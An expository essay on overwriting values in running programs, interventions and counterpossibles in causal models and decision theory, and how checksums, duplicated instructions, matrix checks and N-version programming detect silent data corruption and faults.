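# Redundant recomputation and the limits of overwriting a value in a program

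## Functions, programs and supposing that a value were different

A running program keeps its intermediate results in variables, and a person with a debugger can overwrite one with a value the program did not compute. The program then continues with that value. If another part of the program recomputes the original value, the two will disagree, and code that compares them can expose the change. Engineers use such comparisons to catch faults. Philosophers and decision theorists face a related difficulty when they reason about what would have happened if a computation had come out differently, because anyone can repeat the computation and get the usual result.

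The standard small example, from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), is a pair of calculators that both compute 6288 + 1048. They may differ in design and be on opposite sides of the globe. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows 7336 too, but not certain, because a cosmic ray might have struck the circuitry in just the right way to change the output.

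Suppose two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, are each computing 6288 + 1048, and the one in Paris shows 7345. A cosmic ray or a stuck bit could cause this. A clerk copying from the Paris display would write down 7345, but most of the world would be unaffected, and Tokyo would still show 7336. The claim that the Paris display shows 7345 is easily confused with the claim that 6288 + 1048 is 7345, which is about numbers and which no fault in any machine could make true. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that there is any possible world in which the sum differs.

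The claims also differ in how much else would have to change if they were true. If the sum were 7345, the change would affect the Tokyo calculator and a shopkeeper working with a pencil as well as the Paris display, because they all compute that sum. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of two systems "subjunctively depends" on a function when both systems compute it. The systems don't need to exchange signals or share a history. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators built independently by humans and aliens. Subjunctive dependence is also more than correlation. If the Paris and Tokyo calculators both happen to be pink, their colours are correlated, but the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the Paris one had been green.

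### Function, algorithm and run

A *function* is a fixed pairing of inputs with outputs, regardless of how the outputs are computed. Addition pairs 6288 and 1048 with 7336, and a pairing that gave 7345 instead would be a different function. An *algorithm* is a step-by-step method for computing a function. One can add by columns and carry the tens, or start at 6288 and count up 1048 times. A *run* is one execution of a program on one input, at one place and time. Two identical calculators doing the same sum perform two runs, and a cosmic ray that hits one calculator affects only that run.

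Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, give a good pair of short programs. Both find the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers x and y, that is, the largest number that divides both. One uses remainders, with rem(y, x) for the remainder when y is divided by x:

```
repeat:
    if rem(y, x) = 0:  return x
    otherwise:         set x to rem(y, x) and y to the old x
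```

The other only subtracts:

```
repeat:
    if x < y:       y := y - x
    else if y < x:  x := x - y
    otherwise:      return x
```

When both programs start with x = 18 and y = 48, the remainder program goes from (18, 48) to (12, 18) to (6, 12) and returns 6. The subtraction program goes through (18, 30), (18, 12), (6, 12) and (6, 6), and also returns 6. They compute the same function through different intermediate values, and only the subtraction program produces 30.

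If we pause the subtraction program when y is 30 and overwrite y with 31, the run continues from (18, 31) without an error and returns 1. The overwrite changes only this run of this program. The greatest common divisor of 18 and 48 is still 6, and the remainder program will still return 6 when run on the original numbers.

It is debatable whether these are two different algorithms. Blass and colleagues point out that on a Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) with numbers written as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the difference between the two programs disappears. They argue that no precise relation between programs captures the ordinary idea of "the same algorithm". Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, is more hopeful. He treats an algorithm as the set of all programs that are essentially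 the same, so mergesort and quicksort, two well-known methods of sorting a list, are different sets of programs that compute the same function. But he concedes that "essentially the same" is subjective.

Fortunately not much hangs on this for the present topic. A second computation can disagree with an overwritten value whether it uses the same method or another one. The notion that has to be sharp is "same function", and that one is sharp: two programs compute the same function if they return the same output for every input. (Sharp doesn't mean easy to establish. As Yanofsky notes, the question whether two programs compute the same function is undecidable, which means that no general procedure answers it for every pair.)

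### Replacing one equation and keeping the rest

The usual formal way to change one thing and keep the rest comes from the study of cause and effect. A *structural causal model* is a set of variables with an equation for each. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) uses a definition in which background variables get their values from outside the model, and every other variable gets its value from a function of the variables it depends on. The full definition also includes a probability distribution over the background variables, which is not needed when their values are known.

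Pearl represents an intervention that sets a variable X to the value x by replacing the function for X with the constant x and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. He writes this as do(X = x) and calls *do* an operator. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) presents the same operation in notation closer to programming. The equation is an assignment, X := f(P, U), which the intervention replaces with X := x.

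An example with three variables comes from Makhija (2026), in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*:

$$A = u_A, \qquad B = A + u_B, \qquad C = 2B$$

Here $u_A$ and $u_B$ are background values. If they are 3 and 2, then A is 3, B is 5 and C is 10. The intervention do(B = 7) replaces the middle equation with B = 7. A stays at 3 because it does not depend on B, and C becomes 14.

Setting B to 7 is different from observing that B is 7. Someone who observed B = 7 in the unaltered model, and knew that $u_B$ was 2, would conclude that A was 5. Setting B removes the equation that tied it to A, so that inference no longer works.

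Makhija proves that a model whose variables don't depend on one another in a circle has exactly one solution, and that this remains true after any intervention. One can list the variables so that each comes after the ones it depends on, then work down the list. Each value comes either from an equation whose inputs already have values or from a constant that the intervention supplies. The do-operator therefore never produces a contradiction in such a model. When it sets B to 7, it removes B = A + $u_B$, the one equation that B = 7 would have violated.

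How reassuring this is depends on what B stands for. Suppose B is the reading on a device that normally adds 2 to A. Then A = 3, $u_B$ = 2 and B = 7 describe a broken device, which is possible. Suppose instead that B is *the sum of* A and $u_B$. Then the same values mean that 3 + 2 = 7, which is impossible. The model has the same solution in both cases, and it doesn't rule out the second because its remaining equations don't include the rules of arithmetic that would. This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares want to use mathematical variables. They give an agent's model of the world a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048, and they apply Pearl's operator to another variable of that kind, the output of the agent's own decision procedure. They admit that it is not yet clear how to work out which other variables such a change should affect, or whether Pearl's framework can be used for this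 at all.

Programs add a complication because their steps run in order. In *From Programs to Causal Models*, Icard defines an intervention on a program as a rewriting that sets the chosen variables at the start and stops every later instruction from changing them. This is stronger than overwriting a variable once with a debugger, because the next assignment to that variable may replace the new value.

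His main example shows that timing can matter even when the imposed value is the one the variable would have reached anyway. Bea and Cam would each go and help Alf if he were in trouble, unless the other was already helping. In the program, each of them looks once, neither sees the other going, and both go. If an extra intervention holds the variable for "Bea goes" at *true* from the beginning, Cam sees Bea already going and stays at home. Bea goes in both versions, so in a structural causal model the extra intervention would make no difference to Cam, but in the program it does because the value is there earlier. Describing what an overwrite does to a running program therefore requires specifying when it takes effect and how long it lasts.

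### Counterfactuals and counterpossibles

A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would be the case if something were different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "If cats were able to talk, they would complain a lot." Despite the name, the supposition may be true. A doctor can say that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would have exactly the symptoms he has now, and mean it as evidence that Jones took arsenic. Structural causal models can be used to evaluate many such statements. To find out whether C would be 14 if B were 7, one applies do(B = 7) and checks the value of C.

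A *counterpossible* is a counterfactual whose supposition is impossible. "If the Paris display showed 7345, the clerk would write down 7345" is an ordinary counterfactual, whereas "If 6288 + 1048 were 7345, the Tokyo calculator would show 7345" is a counterpossible. The everyday question "What if the answer had been 7345?" could mean either, which causes much of the confusion in this area.

Counterpossibles are awkward because the standard theories of counterfactuals make all of them vacuously true, as Kocurek explains in *Counterpossibles*. Roughly, those theories count a counterfactual as true if, among the possible situations where the supposition is true, its consequence holds in those most like the actual one. If the supposition is impossible, there are no such situations, so nothing can make the counterfactual false. It is then true that if the sum were 7345 the Tokyo calculator would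 show 7345, and equally true that it would show 12, so we learn nothing from the supposition.

A deterministic agent needs such suppositions to choose well. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) observe in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that the agent will take exactly one of its available actions but has to evaluate the others, which means considering outputs that its decision procedure will not return. In functional decision theory, an agent chooses the output of a mathematical function rather than a single physical act, so those suppositions become counterpossibles.

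For both calculators and decision procedures, we can ask whether changing one value contradicts everything else we keep fixed. Changing the Paris display to 7345 creates no contradiction if we drop the assumption that the calculator is working properly. If we keep that assumption, along with the two numbers typed in and the rules of addition, even a screen reading of 7345 contradicts them. If we instead suppose that the sum itself is 7345, there is no faulty part to blame, and it is much less obvious what we could drop.

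## When a second computation exposes an overwritten value

Take a program that receives two inputs, a = 6288 and b = 1048, and adds them twice:

```
1  s := a + b
2  t := b + a
3  if s differs from t: stop with an alarm
4  return s
```

Without any intervention, the program puts 7336 in s, puts 7336 in t and returns 7336. If someone overwrites s with 7345, what happens next depends on how they do it, because "overwrite" can mean several different operations.

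### Holding, setting once and replacing the equation

*Holding* a variable fixes it for the whole run, as Icard's interventions do. He rewrites the program so that it first sets the imposed values and then runs a test before each original instruction. If the instruction would act on a memory cell that belongs to a held variable, the program instead runs a copy that does everything except change the cell. If we hold s at 7345, the program starts with 7345 in s, and line 1 has no effect.

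*Setting* a variable at one step is much weaker. The definition comes from Gladyshev, Alechina and Logan (2026), in *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation*. Time in their models advances in numbered steps, and a variable's value at each step is a function of the values at the step before. Write $X_i$ for the value of X at step i and $F_X$ for its function. For a program without random choices, the definition comes to this for every step after the start:

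$$X_i = \begin{cases} x & \text{if the intervention sets } X \text{ to } x \text{ at step } i \\ F_X(\text{values at step } i-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

We need one more variable to put the adding program in this form, which records which line comes next. The function for s returns a + b if the next line is line 1, and the previous value of s otherwise. Step 0 is the start, and step n is the moment after line n runs. Setting s to 7345 at step 1 replaces the 7336 that line 1 would have produced, and s keeps the new value until a later line writes to it.

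This is a good model of the cosmic ray that hit the Paris calculator. Gladyshev and colleagues are concerned with this kind of fault, and they mention an Airbus incident in which intense solar radiation reportedly corrupted flight-control data and led to the recall of 6,000 aircraft. A stuck bit is more like a variable held at one value.

*Replacing the equation* changes the rule that produces the value. In a structural causal model, each variable has only one equation, so replacing it with a constant fixes the variable. But several lines of a program can write to the same variable, so we have to specify which lines to change.

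Gladyshev and colleagues handle this with what they call a structure intervention. It changes what a variable's function returns for chosen values at the previous step, and the change stays in force from then on. If we change what the function for s returns only at line 1, we in effect edit that line to read s := 7345. If we make the same change for every line, s stays at 7345 from step 1 onwards. They compare structure interventions to software patches and show that one-step settings can't replace them. Suppose X can be 0 or 1 and its function always returns 1. A structure intervention can make the function return 0, so that X is then 0 forever. A finite list of one-step settings can keep X at 0 only until the list ends, and then X goes back to 1.

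An edited line can also give s a wrong value that still depends on a and b, rather than a constant. For example, s := a + b + 9 gives 7345 on the current inputs and 14 on the inputs 2 and 3.

### What the second addition does

One version of the program stores the second sum in s, overwriting the first. Its lines are s := a + b, then s := b + a, then return s. The table compares it with the original, which stores the second sum in t.

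| How s gets 7345 | Second sum goes into s | Second sum goes into t |
|---|---|---|
| Set once, after line 1 | returns 7336 | alarm |
| Line 1 edited to s := 7345 | returns 7336 | alarm |
| Held for the whole run | returns 7345 | alarm |

The second addition has three possible outcomes. It *erases* the overwrite if s has the wrong value only until the next line writes to it. If we hold s, the addition has *no effect*, because the program computes 7336 but doesn't store it. If the second sum goes into t, the comparison *exposes* the overwrite, whichever of the three methods produced it.

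Erasure can be mistaken for detection, since in both cases the program doesn't return 7345. But a program that erases the wrong value returns the right answer with no sign that anything happened, whereas the alarm gives a sign and no answer. (The alarm doesn't indicate which of the two values is wrong, either. Overwriting t with 7345 and leaving s alone would set it off just the same.)

The result also depends on when we overwrite s. If we set s to 7345 at step 0, line 1 erases it. If we set it after line 3, the comparison has already passed and the program returns 7345 without raising an alarm.

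### The condition for exposure

Line 2 can expose an overwritten value in s because it computes t from a and b without using s. If line 2 were t := s instead, the program would still compare two variables, but the comparison could never fail because t would copy whatever was in s.

A comparison exposes an overwrite of s if three conditions hold: one side reads s, or something computed from s, while the wrong value is still there; the other side depends on the inputs by a route that avoids s; and the two sides fail the comparison. A route is a chain of direct causes. By Icard's definition, one variable is a *direct cause* of another if, with everything else held fixed, some change in the first changes the second. In the original program, a and b are direct causes of t, and t is a direct cause of the alarm, so there is a route from the inputs to the alarm that avoids s.

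*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) states that in a causal model, intervening on a variable can affect only its descendants, the variables that depend on it directly or through others. Line 2 as written does not make t a descendant of s, so t stays at 7336 when s is set to 7345. If line 2 were t := s, t would be a descendant of s and would also change to 7345.

A program could also check the sum by subtracting b from s and comparing the result with a, without adding a and b again. If s holds 7345, the subtraction gives 6297, but a is 6288, so the program reports an error.

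It is also possible for a comparison to have an independent route and still pass a wrong value. Replace lines 2 and 3 with a test of remainders after division by 9, writing "mod 9" for the remainder:

```
2  t := (a mod 9 + b mod 9) mod 9
3  if s mod 9 differs from t: stop with an alarm
```

Divided by 9, 6288 leaves a remainder of 6 and 1048 leaves 4. These add up to 10, which leaves 1, so t is 1. The correct sum, 7336, also leaves 1. If we overwrite s with 7000, which leaves 7, the check detects the error. But 7345 is 9 more than 7336, so it also leaves 1, and the program returns it. The same happens with every other number that differs from 7336 by a multiple of 9. Of the 9,999 wrong whole-number values for s from 0 to 9999, 1,110 pass the check.

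A check that looks only at some property of s exposes a wrong value exactly when that value differs from the correct one in that property. Adding a test for whether s is even would catch 7345 but not 7354, which is even and leaves remainder 1. Comparing s with the complete second sum catches every wrong value, provided that t is right. Engineers often use partial checks instead because they take less computation.

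Some tests need no second route from the inputs. An alarm for any s above 20,000 would expose an overwrite with 99,999 if the program accepted only four-digit inputs, since the programmer can work out the limit beforehand. More surprisingly, a program can find out that a variable is being held without knowing anything about its correct value. Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, do this for variables that can be 0 or 1: the program tries to flip the variable and looks to see whether it flipped. For a number such as s, adding 1 works as well:

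```
old := s
s := s + 1
if s = old: stop with an alarm
s := s - 1
```

If we hold s at 7345, the second line has no effect, so s still equals old and the alarm sounds. The alarm would also sound if we held s at 7336, the correct value. But if we set s to 7345 only once, the code raises it to 7346 and lowers it back to 7345, and the test passes. So this code detects that s is held, whether or not its value is correct, but misses a wrong value that is set only once, which the comparison with t would catch. Ibeling and Icard use this trick to prove that any consistent list of "if this were so, that would be so" statements describes some program. They build a program that works out which variables are held and then behaves as the list requires.

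In a longer program, it may be hard to know whether an overwrite will be exposed. Running the program for a thousand steps shows whether an alarm sounds in that time, but whether it will ever sound is undecidable in general. Similarly, Gladyshev and colleagues say that whether one value causes another at a fixed step is decidable, but that the question becomes undecidable when it is about what eventually happens.

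### Holding a value the program would have reached anyway

The trick of adding 1 shows that holding a variable at its correct value can change a run. That code is odd, since few programs test whether their own variables still work, but the same thing happens in a quite ordinary program, Icard's program for his story of Bea and Cam. Each of them would help Alf unless the other was already helping. A is 1 if Alf is in trouble, B and C are 1 if Bea and Cam go to help, and D and E are 1 if they intend to. All five variables start at 0.

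```
1  if A = 1 and C = 0 then D := 1
2  if A = 1 and B = 0 then E := 1
3  B := D
4  C := E
```

With A held at 1, C is still 0 at line 1, so Bea forms her intention. At line 2, B is still 0, so Cam forms his. Lines 3 and 4 carry out both intentions, and the program ends with B = 1 and C = 1.

If we hold both A and B at 1, line 1 runs as before. But at line 2, B is already 1, so E stays at 0, and line 4 copies that 0 into C.

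This breaks *composition*, one of the axioms for structural causal models that Halpern lists in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*. Under composition, if setting A to 1 would make B and C both equal 1, then setting both A and B to 1 would also make C equal 1. The proof is short for models whose equations always have exactly one solution. When A is set to 1, the solution already has B = 1, so it still satisfies all the equations after the equation for B is replaced with B = 1. The new equations also have only one solution, so it must be this one, and C is still 1.

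The proof does not apply to programs because B can change value during a run. Here B is 0 when line 2 reads it and 1 at the end, so holding it at 1 changes what line 2 reads. The counterexample no longer holds if B has a separate variable at each step, an approach Halpern also describes. Setting B to 1 at step 3 then changes nothing, because it becomes 1 there anyway. Holding B at 1 throughout also changes its value at steps 0, 1 and 2 from 0 to 1, so composition guarantees nothing about the result.

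Ibeling and Icard agree that this works but think it excessive always to require a time. People say "if Bea were going" without giving a time, and they may not know the internal order of the program they are asking about. *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (Ibeling and Icard, 2019) instead identifies a class of programs for which the problem does not arise. These programs write each variable only once, and their variables can be ordered so that no variable influences an earlier one. Holding variables at the values they would have reached anyway does not change the result. Under some computability conditions, these programs support exactly the same what-if statements as structural models.

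In the adding program at the start of this section, no line reads s before line 1 writes to it, so holding s at 7336 makes no difference. It would if the program began by checking that s was still empty.

### Overwrites that pass every check

Suppose we want s to be 7345 in the original program without triggering the alarm. We can change t as well, change an input, or disable the comparison. Each is a consistent overwrite, and each corresponds to a different question about what would have happened if s had been 7345.

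We set s to 7345 after line 1 and t to 7345 after line 2. The comparison passes and the program returns 7345, although a and b are still 6288 and 1048. This shows what the program would do if both additions went wrong in the same way, as could happen on a machine with a single faulty adding circuit. More checks require more changes. If the program also subtracted b from s and compared the result with a, we would have to change the result of that subtraction too.

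One way to get 7345 from both line 1 and line 2 is to change an input. If a is 6297 from the start, both lines produce 7345 and every instruction works normally. This approach asks what would have had to be different for a sound program to get 7345. Philosophers call it *backtracking*, because it reasons back from the supposed value to earlier conditions. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) give a formal account of it in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*. They don't think that it should replace ordinary intervention, or the reverse. An ordinary intervention keeps the background values and changes a rule, whereas a backtracking counterfactual keeps the rules and lets the background values change. Someone who finds 7345 in the records of a machine known to be reliable should backtrack and suspect that the input was different, while someone who wants to know what a flipped bit would do should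 intervene.

Backtracking poses a difficulty that intervention does not, because there is usually more than one way to do it. We could leave a alone and raise b to 1057, or add 4 to one input and 5 to the other. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prefer changes that stay close to the actual values, but which option is closest here depends on how we measure closeness. The three options tie at 9 by total change, but splitting the change between the inputs gives a smaller sum of squared changes, 41 rather than 81.

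The choice can also affect the consequences. In an example from their paper, X is 1, Y is X plus a background value of 1, and Z is X + Y - 1, so Y and Z are both 2. If Y had been 3 because its background value was higher, Z would have been 3, but if Y had been 3 because X was higher, Z would have been 4. The problem is harder when the actual inputs are unknown. Someone told only that s was 7336 has many possible pairs of inputs to start from, and *Transporting the Past* (2026) handles such cases by shifting a whole probability distribution over the background values.

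Suppose we also change the input, setting a to 6297 and s to 7345 together after line 1. The memory then contains exactly what it would if the program had started with 6297 and 1048. In the models of Gladyshev and colleagues, each step depends only on the values at the step before, so the two runs are identical from here on. No later check can detect the change unless the old 6288 survives somewhere outside the variables we changed, such as in a file that the program reads again. If we instead change only a at this point, s is still 7336 but t becomes 7345, and the alarm sounds.

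If we disable the comparison by deleting line 3 and set s to 7345 after line 1, the program returns 7345. This shows what a program without the check would do, which is useful for deciding whether the check is worth having, for example, but it is a result about a different program. The two sums still differ in memory, with 7345 in s and 7336 in t, and anyone who looked at both would notice.

### An alarm is not a contradiction

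An exposed overwrite describes a possible situation, just as a consistent one does. If we overwrite only s, the run has a = 6288, b = 1048, s = 7345, t = 7336 and an alarm, and nothing in that list conflicts with the rest. The list does conflict with the claim that s contains the sum of a and b, but that claim stopped being true when we overwrote s. Line 3 is there because s and t might differ. Pearl counts this as a merit of intervention. In a passage that von Kügelgen and colleagues quote, he says that it lets a variable differ from its actual value "without creating logical contradiction".

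The program only tests whether s equals t. If we instead required s = t in every run, and kept t = b + a, the original inputs and s = 7345, we would get a contradiction, because no values satisfy all of these conditions. Halpern allows systems of equations with no solution, and on his definition any claim about what is true in all the solutions of such a system is trivially true. The standard theories have the same problem with counterpossibles.

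Similar vacuous truths can arise without any contradiction, because it is possible for a program to loop forever. Suppose line 3 instead makes the program loop forever if s and t differ, and we overwrite s as before. On one of the readings that Ibeling and Icard define, "if s were 7345, the program would return 12" is true if every run that finishes returns 12. No run finishes, so the statement is true, and so is the same statement about 13. On their other reading, a run must finish with the stated result, so both statements are false. If line 3 has the alarm instead of the loop, the run stops there without returning anything, and both statements are false on either reading.

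## What checksums, duplicated instructions and independent versions catch

In the examples so far, we chose which value to overwrite, so we could tell whether it affected both sides of a comparison. In practice, wrong values come from worn disks, stray particles, badly made processors or programmers' mistakes, and the same cause may affect both sides. Engineers therefore design checks against particular causes, and a check that works well against one can be useless against another.

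### Stored checksums

The simplest checks protect data that should not change. When a program writes data to a disk, it also computes and stores a short summary of the data, called a *checksum*. When it reads the data back, it recomputes the checksum and compares it with the stored one.

Suppose a file contains 7336 and 1048, and the checksum is their total, 8384. If the disk turns 7336 into 7345, the total becomes 8393 and no longer matches the checksum. But the total wouldn't change if the numbers became 7345 and 1039, or if the original numbers were swapped. Practical checksums use formulas that depend on the order and make such coincidences rare. Different data can still produce the same checksum, because a checksum shorter than the data has fewer possible values.

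A checksum also misses a change if someone then computes a new checksum and stores it with the changed data, which is a consistent overwrite. Nor does it detect data that was wrong from the start. If a faulty calculator produced 7345 and the program then saved it, the checksum would detect later changes to 7345 but not the calculator's error.

Disks corrupt data often enough to make checksums worthwhile. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a NetApp study that followed 1.53 million drives for 41 months and recorded over 400,000 checksum mismatches. It also cites a six-month test at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, which wrote about 97 petabytes and found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted, roughly one byte in 800 million.

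### Running each instruction twice

A stored checksum can't protect a sum that the processor is still computing, because there is no earlier value to compare it with. The program has to compute the sum again to check it. If the first result was wrong because of a *transient fault*, such as a particle strike that upsets one operation without damaging the processor, the second will almost certainly be correct.

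Oh, Shirvani and McCluskey (2002), in *Error detection by duplicated instructions in super-scalar processors*, automated this. Their method, EDDI, works in the compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions. The compiler adds a duplicate of each instruction and gives the duplicates their own variables and registers (the small stores inside a processor). The sum from the previous section would become:

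```
s1 := a1 + b1
s2 := a2 + b2
if s1 differs from s2: stop with an alarm
```

EDDI saves time by comparing the two copies only at certain points, such as before the program writes to memory, rather than after every instruction. It also arranges the duplicates so that a processor that executes several instructions at once can do some of the extra work in parallel.

To test EDDI, Oh and colleagues flipped single bits in the machine code of eight benchmark programs. An average of 20% of the flips led to an undetected wrong result without EDDI, compared with about 1.5% with it.

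SWIFT, a later method (Reis, Chang and colleagues, 2005), duplicates instructions with less overhead. It relies on memory that has its own error-correcting code, so it duplicates the calculations but not the contents of memory. It also runs the duplicates on processor capacity that would otherwise be idle. Protected programs take about 1.4 times as long to run as unprotected ones. SWIFT also checks that the program has moved to the right instruction, since a fault that sends it to the wrong place could make both copies of a calculation skip the same step and still agree.

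Neither method can correct an error, because each has only two values to compare. A variant called SWIFT-R keeps three copies of each value and uses the majority value. Chang, Reis and August report in *Automatic Instruction-Level Software-Only Recovery* that it cuts the number of incorrect runs by 89% but nearly doubles the running time.

As in the adding program, comparing the two results misses an error that occurs after the comparison or was already in the inputs. A permanent defect is harder to catch because it can corrupt both calculations in the same way.

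### Processors that repeat their mistakes

For a long time, most engineers could leave permanent defects to factory testing. Operators of very large computer fleets then found that some processors pass their tests but later silently return wrong results. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines *silent data corruption* as a hardware failure that produces an incorrect result but no log entry, exception or error report.

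Two papers brought the problem to wide attention in 2021. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* describes a system at Facebook (now Meta) that was losing files during decompression. Engineers traced the losses to a single core, one of the separate calculating units in a processor. The core always returned 0 instead of 156 for the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53, though it calculated 1.1 to the power of 52 correctly. The software used the 0 as the size of a file, so it did not write the file.

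*Cores that don't count*, a Google paper by Hochschild and colleagues, reports a few faulty cores for every several thousand machines. One of them made a consistent mistake when encrypting data and the matching mistake when decrypting it, so a test that encrypted and decrypted a message on that core would pass. The error showed only when another core decrypted the data and produced gibberish.

EDDI would have done little about the Facebook core if both copies of the calculation had run there, since both would have returned 0 and matched. *ED4I* (Oh, Mitra and McCluskey, 2002) addresses permanent faults by running the duplicate on different data. Suppose the last binary digit of an adder's output is stuck at 1. The adder returns 7337 for 6288 + 1048 every time, instead of 7336. If the duplicate uses doubled inputs, the correct sum is 14,672, but the adder returns 14,673. That is not twice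 7337, so the comparison detects the fault. An adder that returned 0 for everything would still pass, because twice 0 is 0.

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes injecting faults into a simulated production-class graphics processor, the kind of chip that trains AI models, over more than three million hours of simulator time. Some faults turned results into zero, and others produced infinities or values that were not numbers. Faults that flipped bits in a result usually flipped more than one. Experiments that flip one bit of a value at a time may therefore poorly predict how well a check will catch real defects, especially if the check depends on the pattern of the error.

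Recent fleet figures suggest that silent corruption is still a problem. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* attributes to Meta an estimate that it affects about one machine in 1,000, and adds that operators of large AI training runs should expect an incident every one to two weeks. The title of a 2025 paper, *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, refers to defective chips that pass manufacturing tests at ten times the rate the industry aims for. These figures omit unnoticed corruption, and they are hard to compare because a count of affected machines depends on how hard the operator looks.

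### Copies that vote, and a cheaper check for matrices

One remedy for a defective processor is to repeat the calculation on other processors. With three, a *voter* can accept any result that at least two of them return. If they return 7336, 7345 and 7336, it accepts 7336. If each processor fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, the probability that at least two fail together is

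$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

If three processors each fail independently with probability 1/1000, the chance that at least two fail is about three in a million. The voter that compares their outputs can also fail, and three processors cost a lot more than one.

Huang and Abraham (1984), in *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations*, found a much cheaper check for calculations with matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Take

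$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

Each entry of the product combines a row of A with a column of B. The 19, for example, is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7. Before multiplying, we add a row to A that contains the totals of its columns, and a column to B that contains the totals of its rows:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\\4&6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6&11\\7&8&15\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22&41\\43&50&93\\62&72&134\end{pmatrix}$$

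The last row and column of the result contain the column and row totals of AB. For instance, 41 is 19 + 22, but the multiplication produced it as 1 × 11 + 2 × 15, without using 19 or 22. To check the result, we add up its rows and columns and compare these sums with the totals from the multiplication. The sums match the totals in every correct product, so no processor has to compute the four entries of AB a second time to make this check.

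If a fault changes 22 to 25, the top row adds up to 44 instead of 41, and the second column to 75 instead of 72. The other sums are still right, so the error must be where that row and column cross. Both sums are 3 too high, so we subtract 3 and get 22 back.

The following matrix is also wrong, but it passes every test:

$$\begin{pmatrix}22&19\\40&53\end{pmatrix}$$

The altered table's rows still add up to 41 and 93, and its columns to 62 and 72. All four entries have changed, and four is the minimum for an undetected change. If one entry goes up by 3, another in its row and another in its column must each go down by 3. Raising the entry at the opposite corner of the rectangle by 3 then balances both decreases. The four changed numbers can include totals, so changing 22 to 25, 41 to 44, 72 to 75 and 134 to 137 also passes.

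The check always detects fewer than four errors, but the repair may go wrong. Suppose a fault alters three of the entries, giving 22 and 19 in the top row and 40 and 50 in the bottom row. The sums of the bottom row and the second column are both 3 too low. That row and column cross at 50, the only correct entry left. The repair procedure changes it to 53, which makes every sum right even though all four entries are now wrong. Huang and Abraham avoid this by assuming that at most one processor is faulty at a time and by giving each processor only one or a few entries to compute.

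The cost is small for large matrices. Multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices in the usual way takes 1,000,000 multiplications of single numbers, and the extra row and column bring this to 1,020,100, about 2% more. (For our two-by-two example it goes from 8 to 18, so the method is a poor bargain there.)

Computers usually store fractions to a limited number of digits, so a sum of rounded entries may differ slightly from the total even if nothing has failed. Huang and Abraham allow a small tolerance but accept that false alarms can still occur. A wider tolerance gives fewer false alarms but lets larger errors through. Dutt and Assaad (1996), in *Mantissa-preserving operations and robust algorithm based fault tolerance for matrix computations*, treat this sensitivity to rounding as a general weakness of such checks and propose a way round it.

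No version of this check can detect that someone supplied the wrong matrices. If the bottom-right entry of B should have been 9 but isn't, the program still multiplies the B it was given, and all the sums agree.

### Versions by different programmers

Repeating a calculation on many machines does not help if the program itself contains a mistake. Avizienis (1990) points out in *Software Fault Tolerance* that copying a program also copies its faults. Three sound processors running the same faulty program will all produce the same wrong answer.

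Avizienis's remedy is *N-version programming*, in which several teams write separate programs to the same specification and a voter compares their outputs. He wants the teams to work in isolation and, where possible, to use different algorithms, programming languages and tools. A coordinating team answers their questions in writing, so that it can later check whether any hints passed from one team to another.

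Checking a calculation by repeating it independently is older than electronic computers. Avizienis quotes an 1834 article in which Dionysius Lardner recommended giving the same calculation to separate "computers", meaning people, preferably using different methods. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computing engines, wrote in 1837 that if two different arrangements of a formula give the same results, "we may then be quite secure of the accuracy of them all."

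Safety engineers have used as few as two independent versions of a program. Comparing two versions can reveal that their outputs differ, but not which one is right. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when the outputs of its two programs differed. These responses are safe only if the versions rarely make the same mistake at the same time, because the comparison can't detect a mistake they share.

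In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether versions of a program fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to return 241 true-or-false results for every input, and had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it.

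Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of another program, which had already gone through several million tests. A version failed a test if any of its 241 results was wrong or if it crashed. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times, just under 1% of the tests.

If version i fails with probability $p_i$, and the versions fail independently, the probabilities that none fails, that exactly one fails and that more than one fails are

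$$P_0=\prod_i(1-p_i),\qquad P_1=\sum_i \frac{P_0\,p_i}{1-p_i},\qquad P_{\text{more}}=1-P_0-P_1$$

If the versions failed independently, two or more would fail together on about 127 of the million tests, given the failure rates that Knight and Leveson observed. They did so on 1,255, including two tests on which eight versions failed at once. Chance can't plausibly explain a tenfold difference, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

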